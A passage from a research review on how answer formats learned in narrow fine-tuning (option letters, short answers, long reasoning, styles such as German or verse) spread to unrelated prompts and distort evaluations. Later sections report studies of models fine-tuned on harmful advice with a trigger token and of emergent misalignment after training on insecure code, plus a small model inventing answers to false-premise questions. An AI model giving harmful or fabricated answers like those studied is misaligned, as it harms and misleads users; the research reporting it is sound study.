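Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained separate copies of two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on each of five narrow datasets: 374 short Python programs, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, 571 poems, 1,000 recipes and 1,000 chess games. They then gave the copies general requests from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts like those ordinary users write.

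Another language model compared each answer with one from a copy of the same base model trained on 1,030 varied requests and answers. If the two copies were equally good, each would win half the time. The table shows how often the narrowly trained copy won.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
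| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

All the narrowly trained copies except the chess models did much better than the base models. A model trained only on poems generally answered a factual question in prose. In a blog post, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt adds that a model trained on school mathematics mostly responds to a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe.

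Even so, traces of the training format remained. The mathematics model ended most answers with four hash signs and a number, such as "####1", because its training data marks final answers that way. The more a request resembled a school mathematics problem, the more the whole answer looked like the training solutions. The recipe model began its answer about US state names with a hyphen, as if it were listing ingredients. The chess model responded to almost every request with a chess game.

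A "####1" after a tiramisu recipe is a misapplied format, although the recipe may be fine. Hewitt and colleagues don't report a count of such marks, and readers can't infer one from the win rates, because a judge may prefer a good answer with a stray mark to a poor one without it. The base models rarely gave useful answers before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that narrow training can make a base model more useful, but not how much the same training would damage a finished chatbot.

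Hewitt and colleagues found that the base models already knew a good deal about which answers fit which requests, which may explain why training on poems helps a model answer other requests. Llama 2 gave the correct answer a higher probability than a good answer to some other request 80.4 per cent of the time. Training on varied answers without the requests produced a win rate of 43.3 per cent.

They also wrote three simple rules that adjusted the base model's probabilities without training. One made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, another made it less likely to repeat words, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 tokens. With all three, Llama 2 won 24.4 per cent of comparisons, about the same as after training on school mathematics. Without the rule about stopping, it won only 10.4 per cent.

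Some of what spreads from narrow training could therefore be useful. Poems and mathematics solutions both end, and neither includes further questions from the user. A base model that learns to stop, and not to write the user's next question, becomes a better chatbot, even if it also picks up hyphens or hash signs. The three rules show that such simple changes can be enough, but training on poems may work differently.

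### Why the formats spread so differently

Model size doesn't explain these differences, since the 13-billion-parameter mT5 lost more than the 7-billion-parameter models trained on poems or mathematics. The choice of base model can't fully explain them either, because Yang and colleagues got different results from Hewitt and colleagues even though both teams used Llama 2 7B.

The base model seems to matter, however. When Wang and colleagues trained mT5 and PaLM 8B on the same French translation task, mT5's score on TriviaQA fell from 17.58 to 0.03, while PaLM's fell only from 44.69 to 37.09. PaLM was already much better at trivia, and a strong ability may be harder to override. But the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

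A better explanation is that some formats determine much more of the answer than others. A model that answers "True" or "B" has nothing left to write, and one that begins with a chess move will probably continue with more moves. But a model that begins with a hyphen can still write almost anything, and one that ends with "####1" has already answered the question by the time it writes that. Hewitt and colleagues make the related suggestion that, because chess games begin with one of very few moves, the model can learn the start of its answers with near certainty.

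This would explain why training on labels damaged Llama 2 so much and training on poems damaged it so little. It doesn't fully explain the French case. An answer in French can have any content, yet mT5 also lost its ability to answer trivia questions, partly because it kept repeating the question.

An experiment in *Omni-Thinker* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the answer format. It used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model on the same multiple-choice questions. Both reasoned in words first, but one then gave the full text of its chosen option and the other gave only the letter. When tested without options on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the full-text model got 51 per cent of questions right and the letter model 41 per cent. With options, the letter model did slightly better.

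*Omni-Thinker* attributes the difference to deeper reasoning by the full-text model. Another possible explanation is that the letter model sometimes answered with a letter when there were no options to choose from. Counting single-letter answers could distinguish between the two explanations.

In theory, reinforcement learning doesn't have to change a model's format. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) separates training updates into changes of meaning and changes of style. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" give the same answer to 2+2 in different styles. The paper proves that, in the simplified models it studies, reinforcement learning doesn't create a style preference if the model starts without one. SFT does create one, and the resulting shift follows the average of the task's prompts, so it affects other prompts that share something with that average. This is similar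 to the role of *b* in the toy model.

The paper also proves that this shift can cause wrong answers on a task the model had already mastered, if the training answers favour a style more strongly for some meanings than for others. The letter model in *Omni-Thinker* doesn't contradict the theorem, because its prompts specified letters, which gave it a preference from the start.

The amount of training could also explain part of the disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues trained for roughly 30 to 310 steps, depending on the dataset, with 64 examples per step. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each step, was 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.001 for mT5 and 0.002 in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the training methods differ, but a gap of a hundredfold or more could easily affect how far a format spreads.

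Wang and colleagues chose as their final model the checkpoint that did best on the training task, while Hewitt and colleagues tried five lengths of training and chose the model that did best on 56 general requests. The Hewitt team's method would tend to reject a model that answered everything with equations if a shorter or longer run did better. It works well for testing whether narrow training can produce a useful chatbot, but it probably understates the damage that developers would cause if they judged their models only on the training task.

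A prompt's similarity to the training data also matters, as the mathematics model and the "###" prompts show. But it can't explain every case, because mT5 answered "True" to translation requests that looked nothing like its training data. One could separate these factors by training one copy of Llama 2 on entailment labels and another on school mathematics, with the same learning rate and number of steps. One would then count how often each answer format appears in their responses to everyday prompts at every checkpoint.

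### Long reasoning as a format

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers often teach them to do this with mathematics problems. This training offers a newer test of whether a format learned on one task spreads to others. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems that also set a rule for the answer, such as using only lowercase letters. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent, but the trained model failed to follow the format rules.

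Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that longer training can change such results considerably. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning, making eight passes through the data in 640 steps. The table shows averages over three runs of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as those about length or capital letters. The AlpacaEval score comes from a model trained to rate answers, and higher is better. MATH500 contains mathematics problems.

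| Step | IFEval | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per AlpacaEval answer | Tokens per MATH500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 0.53 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 35.6% | −1.94 | 3,300 | 22,700 |
| 40 | 45.4% | −0.30 | 5,100 | 7,300 |
| 80 | 58.2% | 0.53 | 4,300 | 6,700 |
| 640 | 68.4% | 1.49 | 3,300 | 5,300 |

By the end of its training on mathematics, the model scored higher than before on both general tests, although after 20 or 40 steps the training seemed to have ruined it for other purposes. Its score on programming problems also fell at first, from 37.5 to 15.5 per cent, and then rose to 54.5 per cent.

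But the format did not recover along with the scores. At the end of training, answers to everyday AlpacaEval requests were still more than six times as long as at the start. Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning before they scored IFEval and AlpacaEval, so these scores don't reflect the extra reasoning that a user might have to wait or pay for.

Answers to AlpacaEval requests became shorter after step 40, but so did answers to MATH500 problems. The AlpacaEval answers were about 70 per cent as long as the MATH500 answers at step 40 and 62 per cent at the end. Most of the shortening therefore seems to come from more efficient reasoning in general, and little from the model learning that everyday requests need less reasoning.

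The recovery fits Palit and colleagues' network better than the toy model, in which further training only makes everyday answers worse. But better reasoning could also have raised the scores, so the recovery isn't direct evidence for their mechanism. It also doesn't mean that mT5 would have recovered with longer training. When Wang and colleagues continued the French translation runs to 20,000 steps, they found a clearer trade-off between French and the other tasks.

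Recovery also depended on the model. Granite-4.1-8B from IBM improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 55.2 per cent to 26.5 and had recovered only to 42.3 after 640 steps of training on mathematics. InternLM2.5-20B also finished below its starting IFEval score, at 46.9 per cent compared with 51.1.

Lowering the learning rate didn't prevent the damage either. After one pass through the data at the usual rate, Qwen3-14B scored 54.3 per cent on IFEval. At a fifth of that rate it scored 40.5 per cent, and a second pass raised this only to 41.6 per cent. The slower run had probably not yet recovered from the dip. This weakens the idea that the learning rate alone explains why Hewitt and colleagues saw so little damage.

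The form of the solutions affected the scores even when the problems stayed the same. Ren and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-14B on the same data with the long reasoning removed, which left a clear step-by-step solution for each problem. It scored 71.7 per cent on IFEval and 2.11 on AlpacaEval, better than the copy trained with reasoning. A third copy was trained on human-written solutions, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. It scored 52.8 per cent and −0.45, both worse than before training.

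All three copies were trained only on mathematics, so a narrow subject doesn't by itself ruin everyday answers. The step-by-step solutions came from Qwen3-32B, a finished chat model, and probably looked more like ordinary chat answers than the human-written ones did. The solutions differed in quality as well as format, so the comparison can't show whether format or quality mattered more.

Smaller models had more trouble with the long format. After the same training with reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote 4,400 tokens per AlpacaEval answer, up from 321. It improved on some tests, including AlpacaEval, but got slightly worse at IFEval, mathematics and programming. On one mathematics problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. When asked how to play badminton, it repeated the basic rules,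 drifted into describing equipment, and used terms from tennis.

To see what the small model had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the small model and the 14-billion-parameter model gave each token in 11 long training answers. The larger model's advantage was especially clear on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a conclusion or a change of approach. The small model had learned to write answers as long as those in its training data, but was much worse at predicting where the reasoning should reach a conclusion or change approach.

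## Comparisons of training mixtures: exam questions and short answers

Developers rarely train a chat model on a single task. They usually mix exam questions with ordinary conversations, so they need to know how much conversation it takes to keep the model from using the exam format elsewhere.

The two-parameter model gives rough estimates for a mixture in which a tenth of the examples are everyday prompts with prose answers. The chance of a letter on an everyday prompt peaks at about 34 per cent. It is still about 25 per cent when the chance of a letter on exam questions reaches 98.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the data had no everyday prompts. It falls to about 3 per cent once the chance on exam questions reaches 99.8 per cent. So a small share of everyday prompts is enough if training continues, but a developer who stops early could have a model that answers nearly every exam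 question with a letter and still does the same for a quarter of everyday prompts.

### Exam questions beside everyday conversations

The simplest form of this failure would be a chat model that treats everyday prompts as multiple-choice questions. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained seem like good candidates for showing it. A billion tokens of multiple-choice data made up 2 per cent of their midtraining. For SFT, the team rewrote the same data as chats, added it to the 2.15 million conversations of the Olmo 3 mixture, and trained for two passes, or about 4 billion tokens. They don't report how much of that total was multiple-choice data, but it could have been as much as half if they reused the whole billion tokens in each pass.

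They also list loss masking as off, so the models were probably trained to produce the exam questions and options too. DPO on more than 250,000 preference pairs followed.

Tice and colleagues describe this training in detail but don't report that any model answered an everyday prompt with options. Geodesic Research's *Alignment Pretraining Model Suite*, the public description of the same models, doesn't mention such answers either. But their two-option questions could not have revealed the problem, because the prompts asked for a letter, so a model that used letters everywhere would have looked normal.

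Another of their tests, IFEval, is more informative. The standard model scored 0.62 on it after DPO. A model that replied to everything with "B" would fail many of the test's instructions, so it is unlikely that the standard model replied this way to everything. The score doesn't rule out occasional single-letter replies, or a problem that SFT caused and DPO then repaired.

A later experiment by the same team comes even closer to the conditions that should produce the failure. To test whether harmless training would undo the good behaviour of their finished chat models, they trained the models further on a mixture of multiple-choice questions and Python problems, with no everyday conversation. The mixture contained 1,857,677 chats and about 728 million tokens. They removed the "think" tags from the Python answers because these models were not meant to write out their reasoning. The training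 mostly left the good behaviour intact. But they again measured the effect with two-option questions, so the experiment can't show how the models would have answered an everyday question, such as one about dinner.

Anyone could now run the missing test, at least on the models that predate this extra training. Geodesic Research lists 11 versions of the model, each with a checkpoint after SFT and another after DPO. One could give both checkpoints a few hundred everyday prompts and count the answers that contain option letters. A high count after SFT and a low one after DPO would be good evidence that the failure occurred and that DPO repaired it.

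Another candidate is a much smaller chat model with 973 million parameters. jkminder, in *pretraining-priors-d26-sft*, a model card from August 2026, gives the exact mixture, which is the default one in nanochat, a public codebase for training small chat models:

| Data | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 460,341 | 58% |
| Multiple-choice questions (three copies of each) | 299,526 | 38% |
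| Grade-school mathematics (four copies of each) | 29,892 | 4% |

Only the model's own turns counted towards the loss. If each exam answer is a single letter, the exam answers make up a tiny part of the mixture's 488 million tokens. But the model chooses between a letter and prose at the first token, and every answer contributes one first token, whatever its length, so the exam questions still provide 38 per cent of the training signal for that choice.

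With these proportions of chat and exam questions, the toy model predicts that the chance of answering an everyday prompt with a letter peaks at about 14 per cent and then falls to about 2 per cent. The real model may well have done better, because it had many more cues to use. We can't tell from the card, which includes "Why is the sky blue?" as a sample prompt but omits the model's answer and gives only benchmark scores. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 22.99 per cent to 37.16 per cent, and jkminder attributes such gains mostly to the model learning the chat format, plus some knowledge from the exam questions.

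No one appears to have published a count of how often a chat model trained on such a mixture answers everyday prompts with lettered options, so this failure is only a reasonable inference from related experiments.

The closest thing to a direct count of misapplied formats comes from a study of a different kind of training data. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes small Qwen3.5 models fine-tuned to follow set procedures. The researchers tested two of the trained models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 52 prompts unlike the training data. Ten were general requests and 42 were factual questions, eight of which contained a false premise. None of the answers from either model was locked into the training format.

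This is encouraging, but 52 prompts are too few to rule out an occasional failure. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, a random sample of that size would contain no failures about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers also call their prompts a convenience sample, so the failure rate for real users could differ.

They also used a generic system prompt here instead of the one from training, which seems to have mattered. In the benchmark, 17.5 per cent of the larger model's baseline answers mentioned a "skill block" that the system prompt didn't contain. With the generic prompt, none did. This fits the idea that a model ties a learned format to cues in the training prompt. A developer who tests only with a new system prompt could miss a habit that returns under the old one.

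The smaller model also seems to have learned to invent answers, a problem that checking the layout would not reveal. After fine-tuning, it invented answers to six of the eight questions with false premises. The 4-billion-parameter model did so about once before fine-tuning and never afterwards. The researchers blame the training answers, which were always confident and step by step. They say the smaller model would have refused such questions before fine-tuning, but they give no count, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

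### Short answers in training and open requests in use

Researchers have more often compared models trained on different datasets, some consisting mostly of benchmark questions and others mostly of open requests. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval, where a language model judged each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment used a different comparison model, so the two sets of win rates are not comparable.

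Three of the datasets have "Less" in their names, after a method that uses gradients to select training examples. The table lists the datasets by the average length of their answers, presumably in tokens.

| Training data | Examples | Prompt length | Answer length | AlpacaEval win rate | Average on 18 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 217 | 8 | 4.4% | 47.2 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 147 | 25 | 5.1% | 48.2 |
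| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 17 | 31 | 16.3% | 45.3 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 17 | 57 | 21.5% | 45.5 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 201 | 61 | 36.2% | 48.3 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 44 | 68 | 13.4% | 46.6 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 42 | 443 | 33.1% | 48.8 |

The top and bottom rows show that the model trained on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen requests with long answers, won more than seven times as often as the one trained on Less MMLU Chat. Their averages on traditional benchmarks differ by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at those averages would hardly notice a difference between the models.

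But this contrast is weak evidence about the effect of format, because the two datasets differ in almost every way. LIMA covers different topics, has fewer than a tenth as many examples, and was built by people who chose each example with a helpful assistant in mind. The number of passes through the data also ranged from two to ten across these experiments.

The rows for Less MMLU Chat and Less BBH ICL make a fairer comparison. Both datasets have 13,533 examples drawn from the same two larger collections, Flan V2 and Dolly, and their prompts are about equally long. The model trained on Less BBH ICL, whose answers average 61 tokens, won 36.2 per cent of comparisons, while the model trained on Less MMLU Chat, whose answers average 8, won 4.4 per cent. Neither the number of examples nor the length of the prompts can explain this gap, but the content could, because the selection method chose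 examples to suit different benchmarks. BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks, and training on answers that include explanations may teach a model more than how long to write.

Answer length also doesn't predict some other results. Less BBH ICL did slightly better than LIMA, although its answers are about a seventh as long. Alpagasus Dolly 3k has slightly longer answers than Less BBH ICL, but its model won little more than a third as often. Across all seven datasets, the rank correlation between answer length and win rate is about 0.7, which is substantial but based on very few points.

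It is also unclear what the model trained on Less MMLU Chat wrote. It could have lost because it answered with bare letters, gave correct answers in one short line, or wrote longer answers that were bad. Shi and colleagues also tested it on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers to open questions from 1 to 10. It scored 3.86, while the untrained base model scored 1.16. The model trained on Alpagasus Alpaca 5k scored slightly lower, at 3.62, even though it won almost four times as many comparisons on AlpacaEval. A model that replied to everything with a letter should have scored much closer to 1. The Less MMLU Chat model more likely gave short but genuine answers, which would be a milder failure than that of the mT5 model that answered "True" to nearly everything.

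Shi and colleagues suggest that models overfit when the training answers are short. They tested this by changing the loss without changing the data. Their variant, called instruction modelling, computes the loss on the prompt as well as the answer, excluding the chat template tokens. In Less MMLU Chat, an average example has 217 prompt tokens and 8 answer tokens, so the answers contribute less than 4 per cent of the terms in the loss. The model still learns to answer, but most of each update comes from predicting the varied text of the questions.

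This change raised the win rate from 4.4 to 9.8 per cent for Less MMLU Chat and from 5.1 to 10.1 per cent for Less Tydiqa. It made almost no difference for LIMA, which has short prompts and long answers. Each dataset was otherwise the same, so differences in topic or quality can't explain the gains. They support the idea that something about learning from very short answers is harmful in itself. But the effect was modest, and the improved Less MMLU Chat model still lost nine comparisons out of ten.

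The gains also follow the lengths of prompts and answers less closely than the idea would suggest. Shi and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when prompts are long and answers short. This is true of relative gains, with the win rate doubling in two cases. But the largest gain in percentage points, 9.2, was for Alpagasus Dolly 9k, whose prompts are much shorter than its answers. The method also helped more with fewer examples when they drew samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from a larger mixture, Tulu V2, and kept prompts about ten times as long as answers.

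These results also bear on Tice and colleagues' training, which included prompts in the loss. If learning to predict exam questions made a model invent options for everyday requests, including prompts in the loss should have made its open answers worse, but on balance they improved. The win rate doesn't show how often the model invented options, so it may still have done so occasionally.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gave prompt tokens and answer tokens separate weights in the loss. The researchers trained on Tülu V2, Alpaca-Cleaned and LIMA, none of which is mainly an exam dataset. Their overview averages results from five benchmarks, combining multiple-choice accuracy with scores for judged conversation. This average can help a developer choose weights for general use, but it doesn't test whether short answers spread to conversation, because a gain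 in exam accuracy could offset a loss in conversation.

In 2023, Yizhong Wang and colleagues had already found a similar split in *How Far Can Camels Go?* by training versions of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, on one dataset at a time. Training on Flan V2, a large collection of benchmark tasks, gave one of the best scores on MMLU and one of the worst on AlpacaEval. Training on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT gave a far better AlpacaEval score. But AlpacaEval's judge tended to favor models that wrote longer and more varied answers, so some of the difference could reflect this tendency rather than how useful the answers were.

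Training data skewed towards long answers can cause the opposite problem. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, bare-letter answers became rare after a DPO stage whose preference data rewarded length. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, 29 of the larger model's responses didn't begin with an option letter, and its score fell from 89.29 to 77.38. According to the developers, the data had taught the model to override an explicit instruction about format. Neither long nor short answers are safe by default, so the training data needs to show the model when to use each.

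### Short answers about images

Developers of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have described this problem more openly. Much of the training data for these models comes from benchmarks with correct answers of a word or two, such as the colour of a car. The rest may be conversations with long answers about similar images. An image of a street therefore doesn't indicate whether the answer should be short or long, and the question may not either.

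Haotian Liu and colleagues, who developed LLaVA-1.5 in 2023, concluded that an earlier model, InstructBLIP, had overfitted to short answers and used them even in ordinary conversation. They attributed much of this to training prompts that gave a question and a space for the answer but didn't indicate how long the answer should be. To fix this, they added one line to the end of each short-answer question in the training data: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Users can then add the same line only when they want a short answer.

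The toy model shows why this might work. An explicit instruction acts like a larger *x* for the short-answer questions. It gives the model a clear feature to associate with the short format, so more of the change goes into *w* and everyday answers are less affected. The toy model also suggests that the instruction has to be present on nearly all the short-answer examples, because those without it will still push the model towards short answers in general.

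Shengbang Tong and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 while developing Cambrian-1, another vision-language model, and called it the "answer machine" phenomenon. A model could do well on question-answering benchmarks but reply so curtly that it was hard to have a conversation with it. They found that adding system prompts that stated the required format to the short-answer training examples made the model much better at conversation, and it still scored well on the benchmarks.

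The Cambrian-1 result is stronger evidence than the diagnosis of InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP differ in their architecture, their data and which parts of the model the developers trained, so the difference between their results can't all be attributed to the extra line. With Cambrian-1, the developers changed the prompts within one training mixture. If the short answers had harmed the model because they were of poor quality or about the wrong topics, adding a sentence about format should not have helped much. However, both findings concern models from 2023 and 2024, and current vision-language models may not have the same problem.

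### Changing only the style of the answers

An experiment could isolate the effect of format by keeping the questions and the substance of the answers fixed and changing only how the answers look. Members of Tice's team did something close to this in a later project, although they were studying harmful behaviour rather than format.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model to chat, using 200,000 conversations. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 requests for financial, medical or extreme-sports advice, each paired with a harmful answer. They made four more versions of this dataset by rewriting the answers in German, in capital letters, in Shakespearean English or as poetry. They left the users' questions unchanged, so a model trained on the German version learned to answer English questions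 in German.

The trained models then answered 280 new advice questions and six other sets of prompts, including one about the model's goals and one of 313 forbidden requests. A language detector identified German answers, a simple script identified capitals, and a language model judged the other two styles. Each style carried over to some extent under every training method, at rates that varied with both. Because the five datasets share their questions and bad advice, the topic and quality of the advice can't explain why one model answers in German and another in verse.

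Two details limit what this shows about everyday prompts. O'Brien and colleagues combined the rates for advice questions with those for the other prompts, so part of each rate comes from questions much like the training data. They also treated the spread of style as desirable because it stood in for useful skills that a model should keep, so they had no reason to look for prompts where German would be a mistake. Still, the experiment indicates that a large recent model can carry a format from narrow data to other prompts, even after general chat training.

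In the main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a cue in the prompt could confine what the model learned. They created a new token and trained the base model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly when this token is present but behave normally otherwise. The system prompt contained the token during the harmful fine-tuning but not during the tests. On new advice questions, 21 per cent of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same system prompts but had never seen the documents. On the other sets of prompts, the average rate of bad behaviour fell from 41 to 17 per cent.

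Yet the model still used the styles without the token, although they too had appeared only alongside it in training. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had used a meaningless string to confine a medical topic to prompts containing that string. The difference may have arisen because the documents had linked the token to bad behaviour but not to German or capitals, so the model learned the style as a general change. If so, giving exam questions their own system prompt may not keep option letters out of everyday answers. The prompt might also have to mention the format, as the extra line in LLaVA-1.5's training data did.

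The token did not fully confine even bad behaviour, some of which returned without it when system prompts resembled those used in fine-tuning. The benefit was also not robust in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that the method depends on training details. A format confined in this way could likewise return when an everyday prompt looks like an exam, for example when a user pastes in a list of four restaurants and asks where to eat.

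## Evaluation: what multiple-choice scores hide and how misapplied formats distort other tests

Developers who add exam questions to a training mixture often judge the result by the model's score on other exam questions. That score can't show whether the model misapplies the exam format, because every question on the test should be answered with a letter. A model that answers all prompts with a letter can get the same score as one that does so only for exam questions.

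In the toy model, for example, two solutions fitted the exam questions equally well, but one left everyday answers unchanged while the other turned half of them into letters. Even a longer exam could not have distinguished them. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue more broadly that multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of what a model can write.

### Why training on the format raises the score

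To answer a lettered question, a model has to find the right option and then name its letter. The second step, called symbol binding, is a separate skill that base models may lack even when they know the answer. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) measured how much it matters for OLMo-1B, a small base model, in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*. They listed the options and took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. They also scored the model without letters, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the full text of each option. Then they fine-tuned it on 32,000 lettered questions, half from SciQ (science) and half from SWAG (everyday situations), and repeated the letter test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

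| Test | Random guessing | Letter, before | Option text, before | Letter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyColors (four options) | 25.0 | 31.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| SciQ | 25.0 | 24.6 | 58.6 | 95.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25.0 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 |

CopyColors is a synthetic test of format-following that requires almost no knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model preferred the text of the right answer 97 per cent of the time but its letter only 31 per cent. With three worked examples in the prompt, the letter score fell to 22 per cent.

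The 70-point gain on SciQ exaggerates the effect of the format, because half of the training questions came from SciQ's training set. CommonsenseQA is better evidence, since the model more than doubled its score without training on that dataset. On PIQA, the letter score stayed 11 points below the option-text score even after this training, so it still understated what the model knew.

The new skill was also fairly narrow. A copy trained only on SWAG, whose questions have four options, scored 67 per cent on CopyColors with four options but 15 per cent with ten, where random guessing would score 10 per cent. Models also seem to learn symbol binding later in pretraining than they learn to state facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), models could complete factual statements by step 70,000, answer open questions by step 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions by step 99,000.

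Bunn and colleagues propose this fine-tuning as a way to measure unfinished models, not as a step in building a chat model. They tested the fine-tuned copies only on lettered questions, so the results don't show how the copies would answer the dinner question.

Practice with the format can also distort comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older models pretrained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the gap shrank to half a point.

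To check whether newer models did better on MMLU because they had memorised its questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. When they scored the full text of the options, newer and older models differed by only about a point. When they listed the same options with letters, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the newer models' lead almost vanished when they removed the letters. Practice in answering lettered questions can explain why the lead depends on the letters, which memorisation can't easily do.

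Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider such practice cheating. They recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, argue that this should be a default part of benchmarking. Shared practice makes exam scores fairer but no more useful for detecting misapplied formats. A developer who chooses a training mixture by its MMLU score will still tend to add exam questions, because they raise that score and any damage to everyday answers doesn't lower it.

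### First-token scores and written answers

Even on an exam question, the score may not match what a user would see. Many benchmarks use first-token scoring, in which the software records whichever option letter the model rates most probable as the first token of its answer. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "B" 0.06 and "C" 0.03. The software records B, although the model would most likely have started with "Sure" and might then have chosen C. Text scoring instead lets the model write its answer, and a script or another model identifies which option it chose.

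First-token scoring turns every answer into a letter, so it doesn't measure format. For example, it would have hidden the loss of bare-letter answers in CantoneseLLM v2.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two methods on six chat models from 2023. They asked each of 414 survey questions about public issues ten times, changing the order of the options, and trained a classifier to read the written answers. The two methods disagreed on up to 66.2 per cent of answers for Llama 2 7B Chat and on as few as 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, since a model that declines to give an opinion still has a most probable letter. But the methods also disagreed considerably when the models did answer.

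On MMLU, where refusals were less common, the methods still disagreed on 51.4 per cent of the 7B model's answers. Yet the model's accuracy differed by only six points, from 34.9 per cent by first token to 41.0 per cent by text. Two methods can therefore give similar accuracy even when they disagree on half the answers.

Stricter instructions generally reduced the disagreement between first-token scoring and written answers, but a worked example could make it worse. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", first-token scoring gave C as the 70B model's choice about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly across the options. Here first-token scoring mostly measured how well the model had copied the sample.

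Newer models can fail in a related way. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension question with options A to D and its instruction to answer with a letter. In the same prompt, they then asked how many of 100 readers, who had seen only a short note about the passage, would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the software read the probabilities of those five numbers at the start of the answer.

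In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers together about five trillionths. When allowed to write freely, it answered "A" and then, on the next line, "50". The software read the numbers' probabilities at the point where the model was about to answer the quoted question, and still produced a forecast because it rescaled those five probabilities to add up to 1.

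Those forecasts were no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a forecast is higher for a randomly chosen question the reader got right than for one the reader got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and three Qwen3 models averaged 0.4929. When the researchers began the models' answers with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.6152. Even then, the models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent on another measure, which penalises overconfident forecasts.

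Fine-tuning on exams may not have caused this failure. When Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted question's instruction to answer with a letter, the three Qwen3 models no longer began their answers with a letter, so they had probably been following an instruction meant for someone else. But the scoring software would hide a misapplied format in the same way, because it reads only the probabilities of five numbers and would return a number even if a model had learned to start every answer with a letter.

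Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of all permitted answers before rescaling them. If the total is below one half for most questions, the model is usually about to write something other than a permitted answer. The score can still be useful when the total is low. In a separate test, the words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet comparing the two predicted fairly well whether the models' trivia answers were correct (AUC 0.860). Reading what the model writes is therefore still the best way to find out which format it is using.

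### Code answers in tests of emergent misalignment

Misapplied formats can also distort tests that use written answers, such as tests for emergent misalignment, the harmful behaviour that narrow training can cause on unrelated prompts. In one case of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent before training.

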